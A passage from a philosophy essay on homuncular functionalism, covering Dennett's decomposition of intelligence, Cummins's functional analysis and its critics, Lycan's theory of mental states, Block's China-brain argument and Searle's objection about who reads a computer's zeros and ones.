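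Nizami, who thinks that Dennett does no better than Attneave at reducing the homunculus, would object that knowing cannot come from parts that know nothing. This seems wrong for multiplying, at least, since the machine multiplies although none of its switches does. A critic could still say that it multiplies only because we read its states as numbers. Block himself points out that a gate that gives 4 volts only when both inputs are at 4 volts is an AND gate if 4 volts counts as 1, and an OR gate if it counts as 0. The philosopher John Searle later based an objection to the bottom level of the hierarchy on this point.

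### When the regress ends, and how to measure stupidity

Among the dangers of designing a mind from the top down, Dennett listed giving a part a job that takes more intelligence than the whole system has. Avoiding this danger is not enough, because a part that needed exactly as much intelligence as the whole would start the old regress again. A successful division has to meet two conditions:

1. The job of each part takes less intelligence than the job of the homunculus it helps to replace.
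2. Whichever part we follow downwards, we arrive after a finite number of steps at parts whose jobs take no intelligence.

If the theorist also divides each homunculus into a finite number of parts, the whole hierarchy is finite. For example, if each homunculus is divided into ten parts and there are five rounds of division, the hierarchy ends in 100,000 mindless parts.

The second condition does not follow from the first. Suppose we could score intelligence, and that the whole system scored 1, its parts 1/2, their parts 1/4, and so on. Every level would be stupider than the one above, but no number of divisions would bring the score to 0. If the scores had to be whole numbers, a system that scored 20 could go through at most twenty levels of ever stupider parts, but the division might stop at 3, with a homunculus that nobody knows how to divide. Making each level stupider therefore doesn't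 guarantee that the division ends, or that it ends in something mindless, so a theorist has to show that his own division does both.

He also needs some idea of what the scores measure. Counting a part's functions won't do, as Attneave's homunculus showed, because "understanding what he sees" could be a single function. Counting the problems a part can solve gives the wrong order. A multiplier for two four-digit binary numbers can solve 256 problems. Its adder needs room for an eight-digit running total and a four-digit number, so it can solve 4,096. By this count the adder would be the cleverer of the two. (The philosopher Robert Cummins had another proposal in 1975, and asked among other things how much less sophisticated the parts' abilities are than the whole's.)

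The measure should apply to the job, not to whoever does it. Block notes that we could build an adder with a person in place of each gate, and the job of an AND gate would be as simple as before.

Gessell and De Brigard (2018), in *The Discontinuity of Levels in Cognitive Science*, suggest another measure in their summary of Dennett's early view. Describing each level takes less intentional vocabulary, such as "believes" and "wants", than describing the level above, and describing neurons takes none. Neurons are a sensible place for this vocabulary to run out, though Dennett (2008), in *Competition in the brain*, decided that he had stopped at least one step too early. However, how much of the vocabulary we need depends partly on how much we can calculate. Dennett had said that anyone with enough patience could predict even the chess computer from its physics, without crediting it with beliefs,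 so the vocabulary is only ever a convenience.

In 1975, Dennett used Turing's clerk to define the level at which parts need no intelligence. The smallest parts of a mind may do only what "any fool can do". He linked this to Church's thesis, which says that a Turing machine can compute anything that a person can calculate by an effective method. If the thesis is true, he argued, machines can do everything the smallest parts do, so a psychologist who avoids explaining intelligence by intelligence will end up with a mechanism, even if he hoped to find a soul. A dualist could reply that a part might need no intelligence and still follow no effective method. Dennett already allowed his generators to produce things at random, although a random device would not help the dualist much.

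We can use the clerk to identify tasks that need no intelligence, but not to judge which of two homunculi above that level is stupider. He can also multiply 6 by 3 by rote, so by this standard the multiplier needed no intelligence to begin with, and dividing its task into simpler ones explained very little. Understanding a question in English takes much more intelligence. In 1978 the programs that came closest to it had small vocabularies, and SHRDLU's programmer had written some of its best responses himself.

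## Cummins: explaining a capacity by its subcapacities, 1975–1983 and after

Dennett described how to divide an intelligent task into simpler ones. He said less about why a list of simpler tasks should count as an explanation, or what makes one division better than another. Cummins (1975) dealt with both questions in *Functional Analysis*, although his main subject was the meaning of statements like "the function of the heart is to pump blood".

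Most philosophers at the time thought that such statements explain why the organ is there. Ernest Nagel's version, applied to the heart, is roughly that blood circulates in vertebrates and can't circulate without a heart, so vertebrates must have hearts. Cummins pointed out that blood can circulate without a heart, because surgeons can keep it moving with an artificial pump. Similarly, someone with two healthy kidneys could clear waste from the blood without the left one, yet clearing waste is still the left kidney's function. Even if circulation did require a heart, the argument would only give us a reason to believe that the heart is there, just as a building's shadow lets us work out its height but doesn't explain why it is that tall.

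Cummins concluded that philosophers had been trying to explain the wrong thing. The heart's pumping explains how blood gets round the body, not why the heart is there.

### Two ways to explain what a thing can do

Some things don't dissolve in water, so something about sugar must explain why it does. Cummins distinguished two ways of explaining such a disposition.

One kind of explanation is by law, which Cummins called the subsumption strategy. His example is the tendency of some objects to rise in water of their own accord. A one-litre block of wood with a mass of 0.6 kilograms, held under water, displaces a litre of water, which has a mass of 1 kilogram. By Archimedes' principle, the water pushes the block up with a force equal to the weight of the displaced water. The block weighs only 0.6 times as much, so when we let go, the net force is upwards and the block rises. The laws in this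 explanation apply to everything, including things that sink, and the explanation doesn't assign a function to any part of the block.

The other way is functional analysis, which Cummins illustrated with an assembly line. As in Block's refrigerator factory, the organised tasks of the workers and machines amount to making the product. In general, we explain a disposition d by simpler dispositions d₁, …, dₙ of the thing itself or its parts, and by the "program" that organises them. Cummins called any organisation a program if it could be drawn as a flow chart.

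Someone with enough patience could explain every movement on an assembly line by the laws of physics, but would still have to notice that the movements together produce a refrigerator. That is a good reason to treat functional analysis as a separate kind of explanation. Functional analysis and explanation by law also work together. Biologists divide an animal into systems such as the circulatory and digestive systems, divide these into organs, and ideally continue until they reach capacities they can explain by law. The analysis of the multiplying machine ended the same way, with a magnet that pulls a switch closed.

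Cummins thought that psychologists used functional analysis more than anyone else. For example, the behaviourist John Watson had analysed a rat's ability to run a maze into a chain of conditioned responses, where each response, or something the rat encounters as a result, triggers the next. This also makes it easier to explain how the rat learns the maze, since it only has to learn one link at a time. Cummins thought Watson's analysis had limited value, but that psychologists were right to look for a functional analysis. He credited Fodor's paper on tacit knowledge with the clearest account of the method.

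### What "function" means

Cummins's definition of a function has five variables. There is a system s with a capacity to ψ, a part x with a capacity to φ, and an analysis A of how s can ψ. The function of x in s is to φ, relative to A, if and only if:

1. x can φ in s.
2. A is an appropriate and adequate explanation of how s can ψ, and it relies partly on the fact that x can φ in s.

For example, x is the heart, φ is pumping, s is the circulatory system and ψ is carrying food, oxygen and waste around the body. The heart's function is to pump, because it can pump and because the standard explanation of how the circulatory system carries these things depends on the heart's pumping.

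A part has a function only relative to an analysis. "The heart functions as a pump" sounds like a plain fact because everyone has the same analysis in mind. But if a psychologist found that babies fall asleep more easily to the regular thump of a heart, the heart would function as a noise-maker in an analysis of how babies fall asleep. An activity can have a function too. Stirring may stop a mixture from sticking to the pot, but it does something else in another recipe, or later in the same one.

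We can't give a part any function we like. We choose which capacity to explain, but whether the system has that capacity, and whether the capacity depends on what the part can do, are questions of fact.

The same holds for homunculi. In an analysis of how Selfridge's model reads letters, the demon that detects vertical strokes has the function of helping to recognise an R. If we connected the same demon to a machine that counts fence posts, its function would change even though nothing inside it had. So we can't discover a part's function just by examining the part. A bee has functions in its hive, and a clerk has functions in his company, but the largest system in an analysis has none, so psychologists can analyse what a person can do without assigning him a function.

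### Three measures of a good analysis

The definition requires an "appropriate and adequate" analysis, and Cummins tried to explain what this means with a deliberately trivial example. Each part of a mammal's circulatory system makes its own sound, and these sounds combine into the noise of the whole system. The heartbeat makes this noise throb, at a tempo that varies with the heart rate. This account is true and has the form of a functional analysis, but it seems wrong to conclude that the heart's function is to make a throbbing noise.

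Cummins's answer was that this analysis explains almost nothing. He proposed that the interest of an analysis depends roughly on three things:

1. how much less sophisticated the subcapacities are than the capacity they explain,
2. how different in type they are from that capacity, and
3. how complex the organisation is.

The analysis of the heart's noise does badly on all three. Making a throb takes about as much sophistication as making a throb with some other noises added, and both are ways of making noise. The organisation is little more than the parts sounding at once. We would lose nothing by explaining the noise with the laws of acoustics instead.

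Cummins contrasted this with computing, which can turn an ability to store ones and zeros into an ability to solve logic problems. For example, a machine can tell that a conclusion follows from its premises, which Lewis Carroll's pupil could not do. Suppose the premises are "if it is raining, the street is wet" and "it is raining", and the conclusion is "the street is wet". The machine writes 1 for true and 0 for false.

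| Raining | Street wet | If raining, street wet | Both premises true | Premises true, conclusion false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

One part of the machine stores the first two digits and runs through the four possible pairs. Gates compute the other columns. A 1 in the last column means that the premises can be true while the conclusion is false, so the argument is invalid. Here the column contains only zeros, so the machine reports that the conclusion follows.

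This analysis does well by all three measures. Storing a digit takes much less sophistication than judging an argument, and it is a different type of ability. The organisation also matters, because the same parts connected differently could not judge arguments. The gates have to work on the digits of the same pair, and the machine must not approve the argument until it has tried all four pairs.

Cummins noted that the more an explanation depends on how the parts are organised, the less it matters what they are made of. A bell and a synthesizer may make similar sounds, but we would explain them quite differently. If a person and a computer solve the same problem, however, we could explain how they do it in much the same way.

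He also thought the third measure goes along with the other two, because getting from very simple abilities to a very sophisticated one takes a more sophisticated program. Block's machine, which looks up its side of a conversation, seems to be an exception. Storing and finding sentences is far simpler than talking sensibly, and different in type, but the machine's organisation is hardly more complex than a jukebox's, since its programmers thought of all the replies. It would do well by the first two measures, and only the third shows what is wrong with it.

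The measures have no units, and Cummins admitted that there is no sharp line between a trivial analysis and a good one. They show how much an analysis would explain if it were true, not whether it is true. Each comparison also covers only one round of division, so even a good analysis may leave unexplained much of the intelligence it assumes, which Dennett called a loan of intelligence. Researchers can judge an analysis of a trained neural network by the same measures.

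### From subcapacities to parts

On an assembly line, each subcapacity belongs to a particular worker or machine. In *The Nature of Psychological Explanation*, his book of 1983, Cummins stressed that this need not be so. Atkinson (1998), in *Wholes and Their Parts in Cognitive Psychology*, quotes his example, which is multiplying 27 by 32. Someone who learned long multiplication at school might do it like this:

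1. Multiply 27 by 2. First, 2 × 7 is 14, so write 4 and carry 1. Then 2 × 2 is 4, and the carried 1 makes 5. The result is 54.
2. Multiply 27 by 30 in the same way, which gives 810.
3. Add 54 and 810. In the tens column, 5 + 1 is 6. The answer is 864.

The person doing the sum does all of these things himself. As far as anyone knows, he has no part that multiplies 2 by 7 and no other part that adds 5 and 1. Cummins wrote that the analysis "seems to put no constraints at all" on how we should divide the person into components.

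A functional analysis therefore doesn't have to contain any homunculi, since a homunculus is a part of the system. To get from a capacity to homunculi, the theorist first analyses the capacity into subcapacities and then looks for components that have them. The psychologist Atkinson illustrates the difference with baking. If someone asks how you bake a cake, you can answer with a recipe, which describes what you do. To explain how you are able to read and follow the recipe, a psychologist has to describe what goes on in your brain.

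Atkinson divides the second step again. Psychologists often propose components without committing to what these consist of. A 1986 model of face recognition, for instance, has separate boxes for recognising a familiar face, knowing whose it is and coming up with the name. Finding the brain tissue that does each job is a further task, and the tissue may not divide the way the boxes do.

Another of Cummins's examples is the afterimage you see when you stare at a bright light and then look at a wall. It seems to be on the wall, and it shrinks as you walk towards it. According to Weiskopf (2011), in *Models and mechanisms in psychological explanation*, Cummins explained this by analysing how we see size into the abilities to tell whether an object is there, to determine its distance and the size of its image on the retina, and to compute its apparent size from these. An ordinary object's image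 on the retina grows as you approach, but an afterimage's stays the same size, so when you halve the distance, the computed width halves too.

An analysis like this may fit what people see and still be wrong about how they see it. Cummins therefore required independent evidence for the subcapacities. If we explain a child's ability to divide by her abilities to copy numbers, multiply and add, we should check that she can multiply.

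Weiskopf thinks that psychologists usually have to analyse a capacity before they look for its components, because nobody can work out how the mind is organised just by examining the brain. They use the analysis to decide what to look for. However, more than one analysis may fit the components they find. Cummins allowed that if we can interpret a structure as following one grammar, we may be able to interpret it as following another, and he did not regard such interpretations as rivals. Weiskopf does not think that a supporter of functional analysis has to accept this.

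### Does the account count too much as a function?

The philosopher Ruth Millikan objected in 1989 that Cummins's definition would give rain clouds the function of watering crops, since rain contributes to the crops' capacity to grow. She also objected that the definition leaves no room for malfunction. A heart too diseased to pump fails the first condition, so by his definition pumping isn't its function. But we call the heart diseased because it is supposed to pump and can't.

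Millikan and Karen Neander instead defend a selected-effect theory, in which the function of a part is whatever earlier parts of the same type did that led natural selection to favour them. Hearts exist today because our ancestors' hearts pumped blood, so pumping is the function of every heart, including those that can't pump. Clouds have no history of selection, so they have no functions on this theory.

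Cummins could answer that clouds have the function of watering crops only relative to an analysis, and that this analysis is not very interesting by his three measures. That answer works for clouds, but a cancer is highly organised, and an analysis of how it kills might be interesting by all three. Cummins would then have to say that some cells function as killers. This sounds strange, but it is harmless if "function" only means a contribution to something the system can do.

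Malfunction is a bigger problem. Some of his supporters accept that opening cans is only the *intended* function of a can opener that can't open them. Another possible reply is that a failing heart can still pump well enough under some conditions, such as with medication, and is diseased because it can't under normal ones. But this reply needs a standard for what is normal, which Cummins's definition doesn't supply.

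Homuncular functionalists also need such a standard, because a recogniser can make mistakes. If Selfridge's R demon shouts loudest when the letter is a P, we want to say that it has made a mistake, not just that it can shout at a P. The standard for a computer program can be what the programmer wanted, and an obvious candidate for a part of the brain is the history of natural selection.

Cummins argued in 1975 that natural selection can't explain why an organism has a certain part. Many single-celled freshwater animals have a contractile vacuole, a small sac that pumps out excess water and keeps them from bursting. Some marine species also have one, although they don't have this problem. An animal has a vacuole because its genes specify one, whatever the vacuole does. Selection can remove animals with bad genes, but it doesn't change any animal's genes.

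McClamrock (1993), in *Functional Analysis and Etiology*, replied that this confuses the origin of a part with its survival. What a part does doesn't affect which mutations occur, but it does affect which ones last. Cummins had also argued that flying would still be a function of pigeons' wings even if it no longer helped pigeons survive. McClamrock pointed out that a selected-effect theory gives the same result, as long as flying helped them in the past.

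McClamrock is right about why wings are still around. He also agrees with Cummins that functional analysis is mainly meant to explain what a system can do now, and a pigeon's ancestry doesn't explain how it flies. Neander (2017), in *Functional analysis and the species design*, rejects the compromise that Cummins's functions explain how things work and selected functions explain why they are there. She argues that physiologists use a notion of normal function even when they explain how a body operates, and that selected functions can supply that notion, although having such a function doesn't cause anything by itself.

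### Is a functional analysis an unfinished description of a mechanism?

In *Integrating psychology and neuroscience*, Piccinini and Craver (2011) challenged Cummins's claim that functional analysis is a distinct kind of explanation. Scientists in many fields explain a phenomenon by describing its mechanism, the parts whose organised activities produce it. Piccinini and Craver argue that a functional analysis is a sketch of a mechanism, which describes the activities but leaves out some of the structure. Once researchers fill in the missing structure, the sketch becomes an ordinary mechanistic explanation.

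Multiplication illustrates the worry behind this. A flow chart for repeated addition and one for long multiplication would both give 864 for 27 × 32, and each describes a way someone could multiply. Craver had argued in 2007 that if the boxes in such a chart don't correspond to real parts, the chart either redescribes the ability or shows only how it might work.

Weiskopf replies that psychologists can often find out which analysis is right without knowing the parts. As an example, Rumana (2025), in *Revisiting the Mechanism Sketch Argument*, discusses a memory experiment that Saul Sternberg published in 1969. Sternberg showed people a list of numbers and then, after a delay, asked whether a test number had been on it. Someone who went through a five-number list and stopped at a match would make three comparisons on average when the number was there and five when it wasn't, so "yes" should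 be faster than "no". But both answers took equally long, and Sternberg concluded that people check the whole list before they answer.

His result counts against one analysis, but we can't infer anything about neurons from it. However, someone who compared the test number with the whole list at once might also take equally long to give either answer. Further behavioural experiments or evidence about the brain might rule this out, and a psychologist has no reason to ignore either.

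Weiskopf also argues that a good psychological model can contain elements that correspond to no part of the brain. One of his examples is JIM, a neural network that John Hummel and Irving Biederman published in 1992. It uses seven layers to recognise objects. The first represents the edges in a line drawing. Later layers determine which simple solids, such as blocks and cones, make up the object and how they are arranged. The last layer identifies the object. Like people, JIM recognises objects well when the picture is resized or mirrored, but less well when it is rotated.

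JIM keeps track of which features belong together by making the units for them fire at the same moment, using special links that carry signals infinitely fast. No brain contains such links, and Weiskopf concludes that JIM can explain how we recognise objects without being a sketch of a mechanism. This is not very convincing, because Weiskopf himself says that something in the brain does what the links do, which makes them look like a placeholder for an unknown mechanism. JIM has another placeholder. Hummel and Biederman had no method for finding an object's axes of symmetry, so they gave these to the model by hand, leaving the homunculus that finds them still to be discharged.

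Povich, in *Mechanisms and Model-Based Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging*, argues that JIM and Weiskopf's other examples are mechanism sketches after all. He appeals to model-based fMRI, in which researchers use a psychological model to predict how brain activity will rise and fall, then look for activity that matches the prediction.

Even if every functional analysis is a sketch, it may not be defective. Barberis (2013), in *Functional Analyses, Mechanistic Explanations, and Explanatory Tradeoffs*, points out that making a model more general often requires making it less precise. An analysis that leaves out neurons may apply to people, animals and machines. This is a strength if mechanistic explanations should be general. If generality is not an aim of mechanistic explanation, functional analysis has a different aim, and calling it mechanistic is misleading.

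Some of the dispute is about words. Piccinini and Craver allow the parts of a mechanism to be spread widely through the brain, while Weiskopf thinks "mechanism" means very little if such parts count. His later paper *Explanatory Autonomy of Cognitive Models* places mechanistic explanations and many psychological ones in the same broad class, explanations by components and their causes. Rumana thinks the answer depends on what we want to explain. We can say why "yes" takes as long as "no" without mentioning any parts, but a full explanation of what one person did on one occasion has to include them.

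Cummins can explain how he multiplies 27 by 32 without dividing himself into parts, but a homuncular functionalist is claiming that the parts exist, and has to say what in the brain they are.

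## Lycan: from a method of explanation to a theory of mental states, 1978–1992

Dennett and Cummins described a way to explain what a person can do, but not what a pain or a belief is. The philosopher William Lycan thought the same hierarchy of ever simpler parts could explain that too. He set out his theory in *Form, function and feel* (1981) and his book *Consciousness* (1987).

Functionalists already had a theory of what mental states are. Its simplest version relied on the kind of table that defines a Turing machine. Block, in *Troubles with Functionalism*, an essay of 1978, gives the table for a machine that sells Coke at ten cents:

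| State | If it gets a nickel (5 cents) | If it gets a dime (10 cents) |
|---|---|---|
| S1 | Gives nothing, goes to S2 | Gives a Coke, stays in S1 |
| S2 | Gives a Coke, goes to S1 | Gives a Coke and a nickel, goes to S1 |

S2 is the state of having taken one nickel. The table shows what leads to S2 and what S2 leads to, but not whether S2 is a voltage or the position of a lever. According to machine functionalism, which Hilary Putnam proposed in the 1960s, a pain is a state like S2 in a far larger table.

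One problem with this is that each state in the table is a state of the whole machine. A person can have a toothache, want a drink and believe it is Tuesday at the same time, and can stop wanting the drink while the tooth still hurts. The table must have a separate state for every such combination, so no single state is the toothache. Twenty independent yes-or-no conditions require 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, states.

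Lycan compared a person to an institution with departments. A company is short of stock when its warehouse is in a certain condition, whatever is going on in the accounts office. Similarly, having a toothache might consist in having a subsystem that detects damage and is now signalling it. The toothache can then be identified by the state of that subsystem, whatever states the others are in.

This committed Lycan to more than Cummins's method did. Cummins could explain long multiplication without claiming that a person has a part for each step, but if a toothache is a state of a subsystem, the subsystem has to exist. Lycan also couldn't let a part's function depend on which ability a psychologist chooses to analyse, because a person can have a toothache whether or not anyone is analysing their abilities. He therefore took a part's function to be the biological purpose that natural selection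 has given it.

### More levels than software and hardware

Lycan argued that nature has many levels and that none of them is simply the hardware. He was objecting to the two-level picture, with software above and hardware below, that people usually have in mind when they compare the mind to a program. A neuron looks like hardware to someone who studies memory, but to someone who studies the proteins in its membrane, the neuron has the function of sending signals and the proteins are the hardware. Johnson (2009) explains in *An Account of the Relationship between Psychological Capacities and Neurobiological Activities* that Lycan thought we can describe a thing at any level either by its purpose or by its parts, which have purposes and parts of their own.

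This changes the old dispute over whether pain is a brain state or a functional state. If neurons have functions too, people who identify pain with a state of neurons are also functionalists, and the question is how far down the hierarchy pain belongs. Lycan placed psychological capacities just below the whole organism and thought it implausible to place them as low as brain anatomy.

Lycan's example is an invented face recogniser, which goes from psychology down to chemistry:

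1. The face recogniser takes in a view of a face and says whose it is. It only starts if the face is in left profile, in right profile or seen from the front.
2. It has five parts. A viewpoint locator works out which of the three views this is, and an analyser puts the important features into a code. A librarian compares this code with others in memory and, if one matches, reads the name tag attached to it. A public relations officer passes the name to a motor subroutine, which says it aloud.
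3. The analyser consists of a projector, which lays a grid over the face, and a scanner, which gives each square of the grid a 0 or a 1.
4. The scanner consists of a light meter and something that reports 0 or 1 depending on how dark the square is.
5. The light meter works because it contains chemicals that react to light.

Lycan thought that having a purpose is a matter of degree. It is natural to say that the face recogniser is for recognising faces, and that it has failed if it gets a name wrong, but less natural to say that the chemicals are for anything or could make a mistake. Purpose therefore diminishes at lower levels, much as intelligence does in Dennett's hierarchy.

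The example makes the division look easier than it is, because Lycan divides only the analyser into simpler parts, and the librarian has a much harder job. If a woman tilts her head or cuts her hair, many squares of the grid will change, and the librarian has to know which changes matter. Knowing this is most of what we wanted to explain about recognising faces. Lycan did not offer the example as a real theory of face recognition, but a real theory would have to discharge the librarian by dividing its job among simpler parts.

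Johnson objects to the hierarchy itself. A cell consists of molecules, which consist of atoms, so these are different things on different levels. But "carrier of hereditary information", "gene" and "piece of DNA" are three descriptions of one thing, rather than things made of one another. Johnson thinks that a psychological capacity and the activity of neurons are also one thing under two descriptions, so the capacity has no level of its own. To get from "face recogniser" to brain tissue, we have to identify the tissue that does the job, and dividing the job into smaller ones does not identify that tissue.

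Functionalists often distinguish a role from whatever occupies it, as with Block's valve-lifter and camshaft. Endicott argues in *Functionalism, Superduperfunctionalism, and Physicalism* that repeating this distinction does not take us to a deeper level, and that to get there we have to explain a whole by its parts.

Lycan could accept all this. The heart has a job, pumping blood, and a place among the levels of nature, as a muscle made of cells. A part of the brain that recognizes faces would also have both. Johnson's stronger point is that such devices "are not exactly lying around", and Lycan's theory of mental states needs them.

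Lycan describes a level as a cluster of interesting lawlike generalisations, which is also vague. In *Our World Isn't Organized into Levels*, Potochnik doubts that more precise definitions of levels have solved the problem. This matters less, because homuncular functionalism requires each part to consist of simpler parts, but the number of rounds of division can vary. The librarian could take nine rounds and the light meter only two.

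### Block's crowds

Block accused functionalism of "liberalism", by which he meant that it attributes minds to things that don't have them. He asked us to imagine a body that looks like yours but has a hollow head full of little men. Signals from the sense organs light a bank of lamps, and buttons send signals to the muscles. A card on the wall shows the system's current state.

Each man carries out one entry in a machine table that describes you. For example, one man acts only when the card says G and lamp 17 is on, and he then presses button 191 and changes the card to M. His job takes very little intelligence. But together the men make the body respond to everything as you would, so according to machine functionalism, the body has your mental states.

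In another version, each of the billion people in China gets a two-way radio and takes the place of one of the little men, and satellites display the state card. For an hour, the population runs the artificial body. Block's argument concerns what it is like to be in pain or to see red, which philosophers call qualia:

1. If machine functionalism is true, a pain is a certain state in a machine table.
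2. The population of China could be in that state.
3. It is doubtful that the population, as a single system, would feel anything.
4. So it is doubtful that a pain is that state.

Block rejects the objection that an hour is too short for a system to have your whole psychology. He argues that a system's organisation at a given time depends on what it *would* do if it got other inputs or were in another state, and not just on what it does. This is why a computer has a program even if we switch it on only for a moment. He also doesn't think the population's extreme slowness would matter, since we might meet intelligent beings who seemed motionless until we filmed them and sped up the film.

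A billion people are probably far too few for Block's example. According to Sayan's *A Closer Look at the Chinese Nation Argument* (1987), Paul and Patricia Churchland objected that the mind is so complex that Block would need at least 10^30,000,000 homunculi. That is roughly the number of combinations possible for a hundred million nerve fibres that are each either on or off. The Churchlands have a point, because it is hard to trust an intuition about a crowd that nobody can imagine. But the number is so large because a machine table needs an entry for every combination. *Four Challenges to Functionalism*, by David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson, describes a version in which each citizen does the work of one neuron. This version needs only as many people as there are neurons, which is still more than the population of China but is a number we can understand.

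A functionalist could try to rule out such cases by stipulation. Putnam had stipulated that nothing that feels pain can consist of parts that could each feel pain, so that a swarm of bees would not count as a single sufferer. Block answers with a story in which tiny people build spaceships the size of our elementary particles and fly them exactly as those particles move. You settle in their part of the universe, eat the food and breathe the air, and after a few years your body consists mostly of spaceships. Your nerve cells work just as before, and it seems absurd to say that you can no longer feel pain. So having parts with minds can't by itself disqualify the crowd from having a mind.

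Block does not want to rest his case on intuition alone. He admits that a lump of grey tissue seems no more likely to feel anything than a crowd of little men. But he argues that we know brains can have qualia because we have both, and that we have no such evidence about crowds. The body's screams aren't evidence either, because its makers designed it to scream when we would. This lack of evidence is a good reason not to assume that the crowd feels pain, but little reason to think that it doesn't.

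### Lycan's reply, and what it leaves open

Lycan agreed that machine functionalism is too liberal, but thought his theory avoids the problem. On his view, a state plays a role only if it does so *for* an organism that is a genuine unit, as the heart pumps for the body. The citizens of China pass on signals because officials asked them to, and their signals don't keep any larger creature alive. They are also organised as one enormous machine table, with no subsystems that have their own jobs. The population could therefore match a person's table exactly and still lack the subsystems whose states are pains and beliefs.

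This deals with the case as Block described it. But Block had predicted that any functionalist who avoids liberalism will become a "chauvinist" and deny minds to things that have them. Elsewhere in his essay, he mentions a newly created duplicate of you that matches you cell for cell. It has no ancestors, so natural selection has given its parts no purposes. If Lycan's theory requires such purposes, it implausibly implies that the duplicate feels nothing when it puts its hand on a hot stove, even though its nerves do exactly what yours would. Lycan could relax the requirement and accept any body that holds together and looks after itself, but then a permanent version of the China body, which used its citizens to find food and avoid danger, might qualify too.

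The version with one citizen per neuron makes this worse, because the crowd has every department that the brain has. Lycan has to say either that the crowd feels pain or that it lacks the right history. I don't think the first answer is absurd. Someone small enough to walk through a brain would find only parts pushing one another, as in Leibniz's mill. We may fail to see a mind in the crowd for the same reason, because we are looking at its parts up close. This weakens the intuition that the crowd feels nothing, but it doesn't show that the crowd feels something.

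The hierarchy also doesn't explain why anything feels like something. Even if we knew how the damage detector raises the alarm, how the alarm interrupts other activities and how each part works, down to the chemistry, we could still ask why the alarm hurts. In a 2004 passage quoted in Closer To Truth's *Lycan's Homuncular Functionalism*, Lycan answered that this gap is not special to consciousness, because many facts that depend on a point of view can't be explained unless we first accept that two things are identical. For instance, you can't work out where you are from a complete map of a city alone, but nobody concludes that your location is something beyond the city. If pain is like this, the gap doesn't refute Lycan. But it doesn't support him either, because someone who identified pain with a chemical process could give the same answer.

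Block has since defended something like that alternative. According to SelfAwarePatterns' *Does consciousness require biology?* (2025), he argues that consciousness may require the biological processes that carry out the brain's computations, not just the computations themselves. He admits that these processes may turn out to be computations too, but thinks that at some lower level we reach something that isn't computation. Lycan could agree and still ask why the felt quality of pain should depend on that level rather than a higher one.

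### Searle: who reads the zeros and ones?

John Searle's objection applies even to abilities that involve no feeling, such as multiplication. It concerns the bottom of the hierarchy, where the last homunculi are supposed to disappear. In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, Searle (1990) considers a multiplying computer much like Block's. He says that defenders of Dennett's strategy admit the circuit doesn't really multiply but insist that it really handles zeros and ones.

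Searle denies this. A computer contains voltages, and an engineer has decided which voltage counts as 1. Block had pointed out that we could build a logic gate from a cat, a mouse and some cheese, and Searle thinks his opponents should have found this worrying. Trained pigeons could make up a computer, because we only need to be able to read what they do as zeros and ones, but they couldn't make up a carburettor, which has to mix fuel with air. Searle concludes that zeros and ones exist only for someone who reads them, and that this reader is the last homunculus, who stands outside the hierarchy.

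The reader of a desktop computer is its user, but a brain has no user, so Searle concludes that the brain doesn't compute anything. We could say that a nail uses the force of the hammer to compute how far to go into the wood, but that wouldn't help us understand hammering. Searle made the same argument in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992).

He also concluded that if a thing computes whenever someone could read its states as the steps of a program, then the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern in the movement of its molecules matched the program's steps.

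The best reply starts from Block's point about the hour in China. Suppose a machine multiplies 6 by 3 and goes through a series of states to reach 18. Afterwards, we may be able to pair these states, one by one, with a series of events in the wall. But if we had given the machine a 5 instead of the 6, it would have gone through different states and reached 15, and no event in the wall would have changed to match. In *The Conscious Mind*, Chalmers turns this into the general condition that a physical system carries out a computation only if its causal structure mirrors the computation's. Whether a system meets this condition doesn't depend on the observer.

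Searle partly accepted this reply in advance. He thought that a stricter definition, which mentioned causal relations between states, could probably rule out the wall, but that the deeper problem would remain because someone still has to assign the zeros and ones. He is right that causal structure leaves some questions open, such as whether Block's 4-volt gate is an AND gate or an OR gate.

It is less clear that this matters. Suppose a fish has such a gate between two light detectors and a muscle, and each detector gives 4 volts in shadow. We need to assign digits to the voltages to call the gate an AND gate, but whichever digits we assign, the fish darts away only when both detectors are in shadow. Functionalists describe a system's inputs and outputs in physical terms, and so, as Block puts it, they "tack down" the states in between at the edges.

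This also shows that Searle's reader is not the homunculus that Dennett wanted to discharge. The old inner viewer had to do some of the seeing, so the theory failed unless someone explained him. Searle's reader does none of the calculator's work, since the calculator goes through the same states when nobody is watching. Searle says that arguments for discharging homunculi are "addressed to a different question", and I think he thereby concedes most of what Dennett needed.

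A homuncular functionalist may not need to suppose that the mind works with zeros and ones. In *The Mind as Neural Software?*, Piccinini separates functionalism from the claim that the mind is a computer. The simplest parts of Lycan's face recogniser are chemicals that react to light, and nothing has to read a symbol for them to react.

The two sides still disagree about whether a system's organisation explains anything. Searle accepts that we might find a pattern in the brain that matches a program, but he thinks that only the biology explains what the brain does. He points out that a word processor imitates a typewriter, yet nobody thinks that word processors explain typewriters. His favourite example of a proper explanation is a 1959 study of the frog's eye. But the passage he quotes from it describes nerve fibres that respond to a sharp edge, whatever the shape of the object, and ignore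 changes in the general lighting. This describes the fibres' job, and it would be just as true if they worked by some other chemistry. The fibres therefore look like homunculi in Lycan's sense, which only have to detect edges.

Lycan would add that the fibres have this job because detecting edges helped frogs to survive. In his 1992 book, Searle also rejected this reply. He argued that the heart does pump blood, but that calling pumping its *function* adds our own interest in survival to the causal facts. If he is right, Lycan's damage detector has no job until someone takes an interest in it, and a toothache can't consist in its doing that job.

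## Whether parts of a person can remember, decide or predict, 1971–2018

Homuncular functionalists hold that a series of ever stupider homunculi can end. Some philosophers object to positing any homunculi at all. They argue that even a stupid homunculus looks for something, remembers or decides, and that only people and animals can do these things.

In "The Homunculus Fallacy" (1971), Anthony Kenny objected that psychologists, physiologists and computer experts take words that normally apply to whole people or animals and apply them to brains or electrical systems. He was following Ludwig Wittgenstein, who had written in *Philosophical Investigations* that we can say only of a human being, or of what "resembles (behaves like) a living human being", that it sees, is deaf or is conscious.

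This is a claim about what the words mean. Kenny (2013), in *Myths of the Mind and Myths of the Brain*, supports it by distinguishing two kinds of evidence. People had to watch the weather to discover that a red sky at night may be evidence of good weather the next day, but anyone who knows what "good weather" means already knows that sunshine is evidence of it. Scratching is evidence of itching in this second way. People can itch without scratching, but someone who saw no connection between the two would not know what an itch is. A nerve cell can't scratch, look around or sing a hymn from memory, so on this view nothing could count as its itching, seeing or remembering.

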